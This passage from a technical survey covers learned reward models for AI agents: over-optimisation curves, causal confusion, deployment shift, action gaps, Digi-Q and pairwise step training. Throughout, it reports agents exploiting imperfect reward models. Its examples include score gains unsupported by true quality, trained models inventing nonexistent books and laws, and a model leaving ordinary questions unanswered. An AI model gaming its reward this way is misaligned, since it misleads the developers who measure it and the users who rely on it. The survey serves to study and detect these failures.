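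The first agent's success shows that the reward model was good enough for the behaviour that occurred during joint training. The second agent presumably reached behaviour that the comparisons had not covered. During joint training, exploits soon appear in new clips, and the labels on those clips correct the reward model. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only when feedback was frozen, as it always is with a fixed set of records. Leike and colleagues point out that a reward model has to be accurate about states the agent has never visited, so that it can steer the agent towards the good ones and away from the bad ones.

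Updating the reward model does not fully solve the problem either. In the 2026 paper *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, a reward model that predicted a single score needed repeated updates from an expert model. Each update corrected its scores, but agents over-optimised every new version within 200 training steps.

### How over-optimisation grows

Over-optimisation means raising the score from a reward model past the point where true quality stops improving. Gao and colleagues measured it by using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's judgments of 90,000 pairs of answers. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models and tracked how the gold model scored the results.

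They measured the change in behaviour with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the new agent gives every output the same probability as the old one and grows as the two differ. For best-of-$n$, which samples $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score, they calculated it as $\ln n-(n-1)/n$. That is about 3.6 for 100 candidates. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed these curves:

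$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. For best-of-$n$, true quality peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. With invented values of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, the peak is at $d=2.5$, or about 1,400 candidates. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then predicted results for up to 60,000.

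Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models barely beat chance. A penalty on KL divergence had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. These experiments used models from the GPT-3 era, and the gold standard was itself a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train directly on preferences, so training without a separate reward model doesn't prevent overoptimization.

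Newer work finds similar curves when the reward comes from a language-model judge. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions, with GPT-4o mini grading answers against fixed checklists. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded answers to a separate benchmark. The two scores rose together until about step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2%. The stronger judge's score then fell, while GPT-4o mini's kept rising to 72%. In a similar experiment on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak. Randomly leaving out about half the checklist at each training step reduced that fall to 16 points.

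True quality does not always fall. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained small language models against reward models and checked them with two stronger ones. They calculated how much of the improvement was unsupported:

$$1-\frac{\text{gain in gold score}}{\text{gain in the training reward model's score}}.$$

By the end of training, this share was between 41% and 66%, but the gold score had levelled off instead of collapsing. Wang and colleagues attribute the levelling off to the KL penalty, and in an exploratory run with a weaker penalty the gold score fell further from its peak. When they chose the best of 64 answers, the unsupported share averaged 42% with reward models trained on 5,000 pairs and 17% with those trained on 80,000.

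### Features that accompany success

A reward model can fit its records almost perfectly by relying on something that merely accompanies good behaviour. Researchers call this reward confusion or causal confusion. Tien, He and colleagues studied it in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), using three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target, feeding a person with a spoon and scratching an itch. For each task, they trained a reward model on 52,326 comparisons labelled using the true reward, then trained one agent on the learned reward and another on the true reward. The table lists the figure for the learned-reward agent first.

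| Task | Accuracy on test pairs | Learned reward | True reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10% / 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60% / 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1% / 97% |

On every task, the learned reward was higher for the worse agent. The failures therefore came from the learned reward, not from an agent failing to maximise it.

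In most recorded runs of the feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from in front. Suppose the mouth is at position 0 and the spoon starts 5 centimetres in front of it, at +5. A reward for reducing the distance to the mouth and a reward for reducing the position number both favour moving the spoon from +5 to 0. Beyond 0, only the second reward favours continuing to −5, behind the mouth. The reward model learned something close to the second rule, so the agent moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

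Tien and colleagues then varied the conditions and found several that made confusion worse:

- **Distractor features.** In the reaching task, the true reward depended only on distance and effort, but the reward model also received joint angles and speeds. High speed happened to go with slightly higher reward in the training data, and the agent learned to fold its arm and spin. Removing the irrelevant inputs improved its performance drastically.
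- **Label noise.** Noisy preferences left test accuracy high while the agents' performance plunged. Some reward models with a validation accuracy of 99.5% produced worse agents than others, trained on less data, with 98.5%.
- **Partial observation.** In the feeding task, hiding information about the food from the reward model cut the agent's success rate from 97% to 4%. It brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. An agent trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time with the same limited view.

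Rewards learned from language agents' logs can fail in similar ways. A reward model whose inputs include a refund agent's messages but not the database may learn to reward messages confirming a refund, because these usually accompany real refunds. Adding the database result to its inputs would help only if the records also include confirmations of refunds that never happened.

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six small grid-world tasks to isolate such errors. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops. In a good run the agent stops only at the goal, so still water is associated with success, and a reward model that relies on this cue will reward stopping anywhere. In the other three tasks, the goal usually has the same position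 or colour in the training data but not in the test. Runs with low returns made up at most 10% of each dataset, as they might in logs from a system where failures are expensive.

Their remedy, IMPEC, uses comparisons to place selected runs in a single ranking. It picks the run whose rank would most reduce the uncertainty in the reward model, then compares it with runs already in the ranking until its place is clear. The ranking also implies preferences that nobody stated, so inserting a run into a list of 20 by binary search takes at most five answers but yields a comparison with all 20. The table gives average returns over five repeats. The p-value is the chance of seeing an advantage at least this large if IMPEC were no better than standard preference learning.

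| Task | Standard method | IMPEC | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty grid | 12.9 | 18.1 | 0.10 |
| Moving obstacles | 7.2 | 11.8 | 0.09 |
| Lava | 8.7 | 17.7 | 0.08 |
| Lava with a different goal position | 3.5 | 7.2 | 0.01 |
| Fetching a key | 10.6 | 11.5 | 0.26 |
| Going to a door | 1.6 | 1.7 | 0.37 |

The evidence is encouraging but weak, and no method did well on the door task. Much of the difference between IMPEC and the standard method came from how often training failed completely. In a separate test with 25 repeats, IMPEC failed twice and the standard method six times. The standard method needed ten times as much comparison data to become as consistent as IMPEC. IMPEC is probably sensitive to label noise, which Chen and colleagues kept low, because one wrong answer can put a run in the wrong place and create several wrong preferences.

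IMPEC needs new labels but no new runs, so it suits fixed records. It still can't separate two features that always occur together. For example, if no recorded agent ever stopped away from the goal, ranking the runs can't show that still water is worthless.

### Changes after deployment

A reward model that worked well during training can also fail when conditions change. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, a 2026 paper on tool-using agents, distinguishes changes in what users ask, the available tools, what the tools return, and the whole domain. One change can lead to others within a run. An agent that misreads an unfamiliar request can call the wrong tool, receive an unusual result and soon reach a state unlike any in the recorded data.

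Learned rewards are vulnerable to the same changes. According to *GIFT*, a 2026 paper on robots, a reward learned from demonstrations can give arbitrary or misleading scores when new objects or layouts appear. At the refund desk, a new tool might return an empty result where the old one returned an error message, and the reward model might score the two very differently. A rule change is worse because it makes the old labels wrong for the new task. If the refund period falls from 30 days to 14, a refund on day 20 looks like many recorded successes but is now a mistake, and adding more old records would only strengthen the error.

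Replacing the agent also changes what a score should be, if the score predicts success. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) separates the two sources of error. Let $M$ be the model's score for a step, $q_{\text{old}}$ the chance that the logging agent succeeds from there and $q_{\text{new}}$ the chance that the new agent does:

$$M-q_{\text{new}}=(M-q_{\text{old}})+(q_{\text{old}}-q_{\text{new}}).$$

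On the bulk upload form, for example, the logging agent succeeded 20% of the time, and a stronger agent would succeed 95% of the time. If the model's score is 0.30, it is 0.10 too high for the logging agent and 0.65 too low for the stronger agent. More runs by the logging agent can remove the 0.10 error, but they can't remove the 0.75 difference between the agents.

### Why held-out accuracy misses these failures

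The usual test of a reward model is to train it on some of the labelled pairs and count how often it ranks the held-out pairs correctly. But the held-out pairs come from the same logging agent, so at the refund desk this test can't reveal a wrong score for escalation. In the feeding task, if every test run approaches from the front, both the right rule and the wrong one pass.

Behaviour that is rare in the record causes a milder version of the same problem. If the model misjudges 2% of recorded actions and the new agent has a coverage ratio of 20, the model could misjudge up to 40% of the new agent's actions. Even a test set from another source may not help. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) notes that accuracy on standard benchmarks can be misleading when the agent's current outputs differ substantially from those in the benchmark.

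Experiments by Wang and colleagues show that developers cannot always tell from a reward model's accuracy which faults its scores will produce in an agent. The researchers matched two reward models, built on Qwen and Llama, so that both ranked 79.8% of held-out pairs correctly. Agents trained on the Qwen model's scores invented details about nonexistent books, laws and companies in 97% to 100% of tests, up from 83% to 95% before training. Agents trained on the Llama model's scores became evasive, leaving 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, compared with 10% and 21% before.

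*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, describes work on reward models that reason before giving a verdict. On validation tasks, these models consistently beat models that answer directly, but their advantage shrank and often reversed during agent training.

### Warning signs during training

The clearest sign of trouble is a reward model's score that keeps rising while an independent measure stays flat or falls. In one run by Wang and colleagues, the unsupported share of the score gain grew from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600, so a single check at the start would have been falsely reassuring. An imperfect independent judge can still be useful. Yang and colleagues point out that a constant bias shifts the judge's whole curve up or down but cannot make it fall while the reward model's score rises. Errors that change with the agent's behaviour could make it fall, which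 is a reason to have people read some of the runs as well.

Disagreement between separately trained reward models is easier to measure. Wang and colleagues set a threshold for disagreement that 5% of the starting agent's answers exceeded. As training changed the agent, that share rose to 8.2%. Low disagreement is less informative, because models trained on the same records can share a mistake. Neither of the two reward models consistently penalised answers that accepted a user's wrong suggestion, although the gold models scored those answers much lower.

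A learned reward may also be failing if the new agent's actions move further from the recorded ones. A developer can measure this by training a model to imitate the logging agent, then calculating how often the new agent chooses actions to which that model gives a probability below 1%. This can be done on recorded states without running the new agent in its environment, but it doesn't show which new states the agent would reach.

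A small distance does not guarantee safety. In *Better Call Reward*, a 2026 study of legal reasoning, a model's accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33% between training steps 15 and 45, while the reward it trained on rose and the KL divergence was still below 0.01. The sample was small, but a test on 320 questions after training found a larger loss, of 43 percentage points. Distances are also hard to compare between methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moved much further than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement, so a limit that works for one may be far too strict or too loose for the other.

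## Why near-identical choices are hard to tell apart

A reward model can also fail on behaviour that the records cover well. At many steps, an agent chooses between options that look almost the same or lead to almost the same result. A model can accurately predict which runs will succeed and still rank such options little better than chance.

### Close in appearance or close in value

Two choices can be close because they look alike or because they are about equally good, and the remedy depends on which.

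| Choices | At the refund desk | What the model needs |
|---|---|---|
| Look different but are equally good | Emailing the customer just before or just after the refund | Equal scores |
| Look alike but have very different results | Refunding order 4417 or order 4471 | Attention to the detail that matters |
| Differ slightly in value, many times per run | Repeating a lookup or trusting an earlier one | Far more data, or comparisons of longer stretches |

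When two choices are equally good, there is no difference in quality to learn. Labellers who have to pick a winner will choose at random or by taste, and the model may learn their taste.

A single label is enough to establish which of the two order numbers was the right one to refund for that customer, but generalising from it is hard. The actions differ only in two swapped digits, and neither number is better in itself, so the model has to compare the number with the customer's request, which may be thousands of words earlier. A careful agent's log also contains few mismatches to learn from.

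Small differences in value are hard to detect because the evidence is noisy. Suppose, as a made-up example, that trusting an earlier lookup instead of repeating it lowers the chance of success by one percentage point each time, and a run offers this choice 20 times. An agent that always repeats the lookup succeeds in 80% of runs, and one that never repeats it succeeds in 60%. Detecting the effect of one choice takes about 12,500 runs with each option, but detecting the difference between the two agents takes only about 40 runs of each. If the records include agents that have consistent habits like these and are otherwise alike, comparing whole runs takes far less data than comparing single steps.

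### How many comparisons a small gap needs

The same problem affects preferences. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward gap of 1 means that judges prefer the better option 73% of the time, and a gap of 0.1 means 52.5%. If $p$ is that preference rate and $n$ the number of independent comparisons, the expected 95% interval excludes a tie when

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}<p-\frac12,\qquad\text{so}\qquad n>\frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{(p-\frac12)^2}.$$

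This gives about 14 comparisons for a gap of 1 and about 1,540 for a gap of 0.1. For small gaps, $p-\frac12$ is about a quarter of the gap, so a gap one-tenth the size needs about a hundred times as many comparisons. With these numbers, a sample has only about a 50% chance of excluding a tie. Raising that chance to 80% takes about twice as many comparisons.

A reward model can combine evidence from similar pairs of actions, so it doesn't need 1,540 labels for each pair. This works if the pairs share a feature that explains the difference, such as whether the agent read the order before paying. Combining the pairs helps much less if each small difference has its own cause.

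### Predicting success without looking at the action

Training on outcome labels also does little to make a model sensitive to the action, because one action usually explains only a small part of the variation in success. Requests differ greatly in difficulty, an agent can undo many of its mistakes, and much else happens before the run ends.

If the success rates in the earlier table of easy and hard refund requests are exact, difficulty accounts for 3.5% of the variance in outcomes and the first action for only 0.2%. The rest comes from later events and from differences that the table doesn't record. A model that predicts success from difficulty alone has a mean squared error of 0.1526, and adding the first action reduces it only to 0.1523. Training therefore barely penalises a model for leaving out the nine-point advantage of checking first on easy requests.

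Researchers have found a similar imbalance in reinforcement learning. *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) divides the noise in a training update into parts due to the state, the action and later events. In one of its tasks, the action contributed much less noise than later events did.

In *From Outcomes to Steps*, Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026) tested whether value functions for language agents could rank actions in WebShop and ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form. From the same point in a run, they sampled several actions and continued the run several times after each one to estimate its value. The value functions ranked pairs of actions less accurately the further a decision was from the end of the run, and accuracy was close to chance for the most distant third of decisions. But a few continuations give only a rough estimate of an action's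 value, so even a perfect value function would appear to make mistakes when the true values of two actions are close.

*VinePPO* (2024) used a more precise reference, with 256 continuations from each step of a language model's reasoning. The value network's accuracy gradually rose to 65%, but for most of training it picked the best next step at a rate close to chance. In both studies the agents kept producing new runs during training, which is not possible with fixed records.

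### When a small gap is harmless

The action gap is the difference in value between the best action in a state and the second best. Farahmand (2011), in *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning*, used it to explain why agents often act almost perfectly while their value estimates are still far from correct.

Suppose there are two actions and every estimated value is within 0.03 of the truth. If the true values differ by more than 0.06, the better action still gets the higher estimate. Otherwise, the agent may choose the wrong action, but each such mistake loses at most 0.06.

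The total loss also depends on how common small gaps are. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest error in the estimates, and suppose that the share of states with a gap between 0 and $t$ is at most $c\,t^{\zeta}$. A larger $\zeta$ means that very small gaps are rarer. A wrong choice costs at most $2\varepsilon$ and can occur in at most a share $c(2\varepsilon)^{\zeta}$ of states. Multiplying these gives the bound

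$$\text{loss}\le 2^{1+\zeta}\,c\,C\,\varepsilon^{1+\zeta},$$

where $C$ adds up the losses over future steps and grows when the agent visits states that the best agent rarely visits. With $\zeta=1$, halving the error cuts the bound to a quarter. In Farahmand's example, a random walk along a chain of 500 states, the loss shrank roughly as the error to the power of 1.85.

This result does not help with orders 4417 and 4471. A model that cannot tell them apart has an error of at least half the gap between them, and that gap is large. The result is also weaker for long runs, because $C$ is at least $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 for a discount factor of 0.99.

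A gap measures how much an agent loses from one lapse if it acts perfectly afterwards, but a model that gets a choice wrong will probably get it wrong every time. *Increasing the Action Gap* (Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of an agent that is repeatedly offered cake, which is pleasant but may lead to a permanently bad state. An error the size of the gap is enough to make the agent eat cake whenever it can. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent loses about twice as much from this habit as from a single lapse, because the bad state soon ends the series of choices. If the same choice came up at every step forever, it would lose 100 times as much as from a single lapse.

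Bellemare and colleagues also studied a simulated bicycle that an agent must balance and ride to a goal a kilometre away. Each step lasts a hundredth of a second and a successful ride takes 50,000 steps or more, so the choice made at any one step hardly affects the ride. Agents trained with the standard value update at first learned to ride in endless circles. A modified update lowered the values of worse actions without changing which action was best, and agents trained with it learned to balance and reach the goal sooner.

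Agents may learn badly because the gaps vary widely in size between states, rather than because the gaps are small. *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proposes this explanation for poor learning with low discount factors. It tested the size of the gaps and their size relative to the values, and neither explained the problem. The proposal is plausible, since a network precise enough for the large gaps may still miss the small ones.

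For fixed records, *Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Value and Density-Ratio Realizability* (2022) proves that an algorithm can find a nearly optimal agent if the action gap is always positive, but the algorithm needs more data as the gap shrinks. The proof limits how often the learned agent disagrees with the best one, so it treats a harmless disagreement between nearly equal actions the same as a harmful one. It may therefore overstate how much data is needed.

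### Digi-Q and the ignored action

Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *Digi-Q* while learning Q-values from old runs of a phone-control agent. The agent sees a screenshot of an Android phone and responds with a command, such as a click at given coordinates. The records contained roughly 1,000 to 1,300 runs for each of two sets of tasks, general phone use and web shopping. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, judged whether the agent had completed its task.

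The Q-function was a small network on top of LLaVA-1.5, a model that takes images and text as input. Bai and colleagues kept LLaVA-1.5 frozen and trained the small network by temporal-difference learning. They warn that if the frozen model's features contain too little information about the action, the Q-function may learn only how promising the screen is, regardless of the action, or training may amplify errors in the estimated values of unrecorded actions. LLaVA-1.5 could describe a screen but often couldn't predict whether a particular click would open a new page.

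Their remedy was to fine-tune LLaVA-1.5 first on a simpler question, whether an action changes the screen. For a recorded action $a_t$ between screens $s_t$ and $s_{t+1}$, the label is

$$y_t=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } d(s_t,s_{t+1})<\epsilon\\ 1 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $d$ measures the difference between the two images and $\epsilon$ is a threshold. The labels cost nothing, because the log already contains both screens. To answer correctly, the model has to notice what the agent did. A click on the search button changes the page, while a click just beside it usually leaves the page as it was. Bai and colleagues then froze the fine-tuned model and used its features to train the Q-function.

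They used the Q-function to train a new agent without running the phone again, using a method they call best-of-N policy extraction. For each recorded screen, a model trained to imitate the logging agent proposed 16 actions, and the Q-function scored them. The new agent learned to imitate the highest-scoring action if its estimated advantage was positive.

On test tasks, Digi-Q succeeded 71.2% of the time in general phone use and 58.0% in web shopping. DigiRL, the best earlier offline method, scored 59.0% and 47.6%. The average relative gain was 21.2%, or about 11 percentage points. DigiRL estimates the value of each screen but not of each possible action. When DigiRL could also practise on the phone, it scored 74.5% and 57.3%, about the same as Digi-Q without practice.

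The size of the gain is uncertain. Each test used 96 tasks. Gemini 1.5 Pro provided both the training rewards and the test verdicts, so an agent could benefit from its mistakes. Bai and colleagues also reused the published results for DigiRL but trained Digi-Q on newer records with a higher success rate. In a separate comparison, Digi-Q did better than DigiRL with every amount of data they tried, down to 256 runs.

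They also changed one part of the method at a time and measured success on the web-shopping test:

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Logging agent | 25.0% |
| Features from LLaVA-1.5 without fine-tuning | 31.9% |
| Features from BLIP-2 and BERT, older image and text models | 47.6% |
| Monte Carlo returns instead of temporal-difference learning | 37.5% |
| Policy gradient instead of best-of-N extraction | 37.5% |
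| Weighted imitation of recorded actions instead of best-of-N extraction | 19.4% |
| Full method | 58.0% |

The features and the way the agent learned from the scores both made a large difference. The last three versions in the table used the same Q-function, yet their success rates ranged from 19.4% to 58.0%. Weighted imitation can only change the weight on the recorded action, while best-of-N extraction can replace that action with a better one. Results improved steadily as the number of proposed actions rose from 1 to 16.

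Bai and colleagues are inconsistent about which version ignored the action. In one passage, it is the version with unmodified LLaVA-1.5 features. In another, it is the version with BLIP-2 and BERT, while the unmodified LLaVA-1.5 version is sensitive to the action but cannot distinguish clicks at different positions. The first account fits the results better, because a function that ignores the action cannot rank candidate actions and would be unlikely to raise success from 25.0% to 47.6%.

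The screen-change question helps a model recognise clicks that do nothing, a common fault in phone control. But refunding order 4417 and refunding order 4471 both change the screen, so the question doesn't help the model learn to tell them apart.

### Later ways to keep the action in view

In *Best-of-Q*, Biré, Santos and Yuan (2026) use a similar Q-function to choose a web agent's actions while it runs, instead of using it to train a new agent. They leave the agent unchanged, ask it for three possible actions at each step and carry out the one with the highest Q-value. On WebVoyager, a benchmark of tasks on live websites, this raised the success rate of a Qwen2.5-VL-7B agent from 38.8% to 55.7%. Choosing among the three at random gave 40.3%, so the Q-function was responsible for most of the gain. A GPT-4.1 agent improved from 82.4% to 88.8%. They trained the Q-functions on thousands of runs,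 some of which they collected with earlier versions of the same Q-function, so the records were not fixed.

Biré and colleagues also examined a flight-booking task that the smaller agent always failed, taking GPT-4.1's successful run as the correct answer. In about half the steps, the correct action was not among the three candidates. The Q-function chose the correct action in 13.6% of steps and passed over it in the other 36.2%. They conclude that the agent's proposals are the main bottleneck. But when the correct action was available, the Q-function chose it only 27% of the time, less often than a random choice among three would. This was one task, picked because the agent failed it, and other routes could also have worked. Still, it shows that a Q-function can improve the average result considerably and not help on a particular hard task.

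Other work changes the model so that information about the action is not easily lost. In *Q-VGM* (2026), a method for robots, the scene description is much larger than the action description, so the network receives the action again at every hidden layer. The value model in *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (2025) learns to describe an action's consequences in words before evaluating it. If the model predicts the consequences correctly, this description could reveal that a refund would go to the wrong order.

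### Weak separation slows training

Even correct rankings can be a poor training signal if the scores are too close together. In reinforcement learning, an agent typically tries several outputs and becomes more likely to produce those that score above average. If all the outputs get nearly the same score, the agent barely changes.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* measures this with reward variance, the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to an agent's outputs for the same request. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two randomly chosen outputs:

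$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(r(y)-r(y'))^2\big].$$

The paper proves that the training time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance to the power of −1/3, so if the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this minimum rises tenfold. This holds for improvements in the true reward as well as the learned one, however accurately the reward model ranks the outputs.

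The experiments trained a small language model, Pythia-2.8B, and treated a larger reward model's scores as the true reward. One of the reward models used for training ranked every pair correctly but gave the outputs similar scores, with a variance of 0.111. The agent trained with it improved much more slowly than agents trained with less accurate models, whose variances ranged from 0.314 to 0.630. Across the reward models, the improvement in true reward after one pass through the data had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the agent's own outputs. These correlations come from a handful of reward models, including the one built to have low variance, so they don't show that accuracy is generally unhelpful. With longer training, the gains from the less accurate models levelled off sooner and could reverse.

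A reward model needs accuracy as well as high variance. In another experiment, one public reward model gave the most widely spread scores for every agent tested. The agents' scores from that model rose the most, but their true reward did not rise the most, because the model was inaccurate.

Multiplying every score by ten enlarges the errors as much as the gaps, so close choices remain just as hard to rank. Suppose two actions have true values of 0.80 and 0.82, and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05. The model then ranks the worse action higher 39% of the time. Some training methods subtract the average score and divide by the standard deviation. With two candidates, this always produces +1 and −1, however small the gap, so 39% of the updates train the agent toward the worse action, as strongly as if the gap were large. With a true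 gap of 0.20, only about 0.2% of updates would favor the worse action.

How well a reward model's scores separate candidates also depends on the agent. In tests with several language models and four public reward models, the reward model that produced the most improvement differed from one language model to another. A reward model trained on a weak agent's records might clearly separate broken tool calls from valid ones, but give nearly the same score to every candidate from a stronger agent that makes only valid calls.

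Best-of-N selection doesn't have this problem when the ranking is correct, because it uses only the order of the scores. A perfectly accurate reward model is therefore always the best choice for selection, even if its scores differ only in the third decimal place. But when the gaps between scores are smaller than the model's errors, selection is as vulnerable to noise as training.

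## Training a reward model to separate close alternatives

A reward model can learn from individually labeled actions or from pairs of actions that a judge has compared. Pairs in which both actions follow exactly the same history are usually the most useful for teaching the model to tell close alternatives apart.

### Comparing actions after the same history

Suppose a customer wants a refund for order 4417 and the case looks easy. A model might add 2 points for the promising case and a smaller amount for the action (the figures are invented):

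$$\begin{aligned}
r(\text{history},\ \text{refund 4417})&=2.0+0.4=2.4\\
r(\text{history},\ \text{refund 4471})&=2.0-0.6=1.4
\end{aligned}$$

The difference is 1.0. The 2 points for the history cancel because they are the same whichever action the agent took. Training on the difference therefore doesn't reward the model for recognising an easy case, whereas training on outcome labels rewards this far more than attention to the action. The model still needs the history, because only the history shows which order the customer meant. If the two actions came from different requests, the model could often rank them correctly by difficulty alone.

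Because of the cancellation, such pairs can't show that one run's third step was better than another run's eighth. Like other comparisons, they also don't show whether either action was acceptable. A developer who needs a threshold for stopping the agent, or who wants to add up scores over a run, should keep some absolute labels in the training.

Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, illustrate the other side of the choice with a correct step that scores 0.85 and a subtly wrong one that scores 0.80. The usual loss for scoring steps alone is

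$$-\log s^+-\log(1-s^-),$$

where $s^+$ and $s^-$ are the two scores. The wrong step contributes 1.61 to this loss and the correct step only 0.16, so most of the pressure is to push 0.80 towards zero. Because the two steps share most of their content, this can drag the correct step down too. The pairwise loss, $-\log\sigma(s^+-s^-)$, depends only on the gap of 0.05 and pushes the two scores apart with equal force.

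### Whole runs or single steps

Pairs of whole runs are the easiest to collect. *OffSeeker* (2026), which trains a research agent offline, ranks several runs of each task and pairs the best two with the worst two. After dropping ties, it has about 21,000 pairs.

Such pairs give a stable signal because they follow the final outcome, but Gao, Sun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Solving the Granularity Mismatch* that the pairs don't show which part of a long run decided that outcome. Lining up two runs step by step doesn't solve this. *Mobile GUI Agent Privacy Personalization with Trajectory Induced Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that runs of different lengths need placeholder steps, which then enter the loss as if they carried a preference.

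Step pairs assign credit to a single decision, but they require knowing which action was better. Gao and colleagues estimate this by letting an agent depart from an expert's run at each step and finish the task itself, though the estimates are noisy with only a few continuations per step. As a compromise, they compare groups of actions that form a subtask, such as fetching an apple from the fridge. A language model divides the expert's run into subtasks, and the agent attempts each one from the same starting point with the same number of actions. Training begins with short subtasks and large differences in value, then adds longer subtasks and smaller differences. *STARE-VLA* (2025) applies a similar idea to robots by comparing stages of a task. Fixed records can still be divided into subtasks, but the agent can't make new attempts at them.

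Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *TGPO*, report a success rate of 78.6% for their method of training web agents on 50 shopping tasks, compared with 72.1% for ordinary direct preference optimisation. Both methods used step-level labels, so the 6.5-point gap can't be due to pairing whole runs. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a guide for practitioners, nevertheless cites TGPO as the source for its claim that pairing whole runs lowers the success rate by about 6.5%.

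Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to finer rewards and to a weight that emphasises important decisions. The weight is the difference in reward between the two actions, divided by the standard deviation of the rewards for all actions in that state. When the records hold only two actions from a state, the weight is always 2, whatever the difference in reward, so it can pick out important decisions only where there are three or more actions.

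In a more relevant experiment from the same paper, Chen and colleagues used KTO, which learns from single examples marked good or bad. One version gave every step the label of its run, and the other derived step labels by combining the runs of each task. The derived labels raised success from 27.1% to 34.4% on 300 tasks from real websites, and from 72.9% to 77.6% on the shopping tasks. If the two sets of 300 results are independent, the 95% interval for the gain on real websites is about 0 to 15 points. Step labels probably help, but this experiment did not use pairs, so any loss in success from pairing whole runs remains unmeasured.

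Verma recommends grouping recorded steps by web address, page contents and goal, then pairing an action that passed an automatic check with one that failed it in the same situation. This advice doesn't depend on the figure.

### When there is no second action from the same state

Long text records rarely contain two actions after identical histories, so one remedy is to ignore differences that don't matter. Chen and colleagues merge two web pages if their addresses match apart from inessential parameters, and if either the screenshots are identical or the agent has taken consistent actions since the address last changed. In their data, this revealed many cases where whole-run labels marked the same action in the same state correct in one run and wrong in another. The contradiction rate was 39% on the real websites and 27% on the shopping tasks. For the refund desk, a developer might match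 cases by order status, amount and policy version. This could merge cases that should stay separate, since two cases can look the same on screen even if one customer has already had a refund.

If no states match, similar runs can be compared instead. *Counterfactual Transport Flows for Offline Conservative Trajectory Refinement* (2026) pairs each run with the most similar recorded run that did better by at least a set margin. This assumes that similar runs differ in outcome mainly because of the agent's decisions, not because of circumstances missing from the log. The refund records violate that assumption if they omit how difficult each request was, because the agent refunded at once only when the request was easy.

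A language model can also supply the missing action. In *ToolPRMBench*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) cut a correct run off at some step and ask a model to propose the next action, without carrying it out. If the proposal uses a different tool or different key arguments, they treat the recorded action as correct and the proposal as wrong. These comparisons can be made at almost any step and can include mistakes the logging agent never made.

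But a different action isn't necessarily wrong, since an agent might find the same payment by order number or by customer name. Li and colleagues therefore had three language models judge whether the recorded action was strictly better. They kept the pairs for which all three judged that it was, dropped those for which none did, and had people review some of the rest. People agreed with the models on 96 of 100 sampled pairs.

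The reward model may also learn to recognise a language model's style if that model generated every wrong action and every correct one came from the log. This risk is greater for messages to customers than for short tool calls. Including generated actions that are better than the recorded ones would make style a weaker cue. Li and colleagues found that two reward models trained by ordinary supervised learning did well on familiar kinds of data, but their performance fell by a relative 20.4% and 13.6% on unfamiliar kinds. They suspect that the models had learned patterns specific to the training data.

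If the developer has a sandbox, it is safer to try the alternative. *TSBPO* (2026) replays a recorded history up to a given point and then takes other actions from there. Other methods, listed in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, replace a failed step only with an alternative that has worked when run. Running actions means the learning is no longer purely offline, but even a few hundred replays would show how often the generated actions are mislabeled.

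### PRISM and plausible wrong steps

Close alternatives are a particular problem when a reward model accepts most of what it sees. Agrawal and colleagues studied this in mathematical reasoning using PRM800K, a set of solutions with a label for each step, where 73.1% of steps are correct but only 14.2% of full solutions are. One wrong step makes a solution wrong, so failed solutions can consist mostly of correct steps. If errors were independent, a six-step solution with a 73.1% chance of being right at each step would have a 15% chance of being right throughout.

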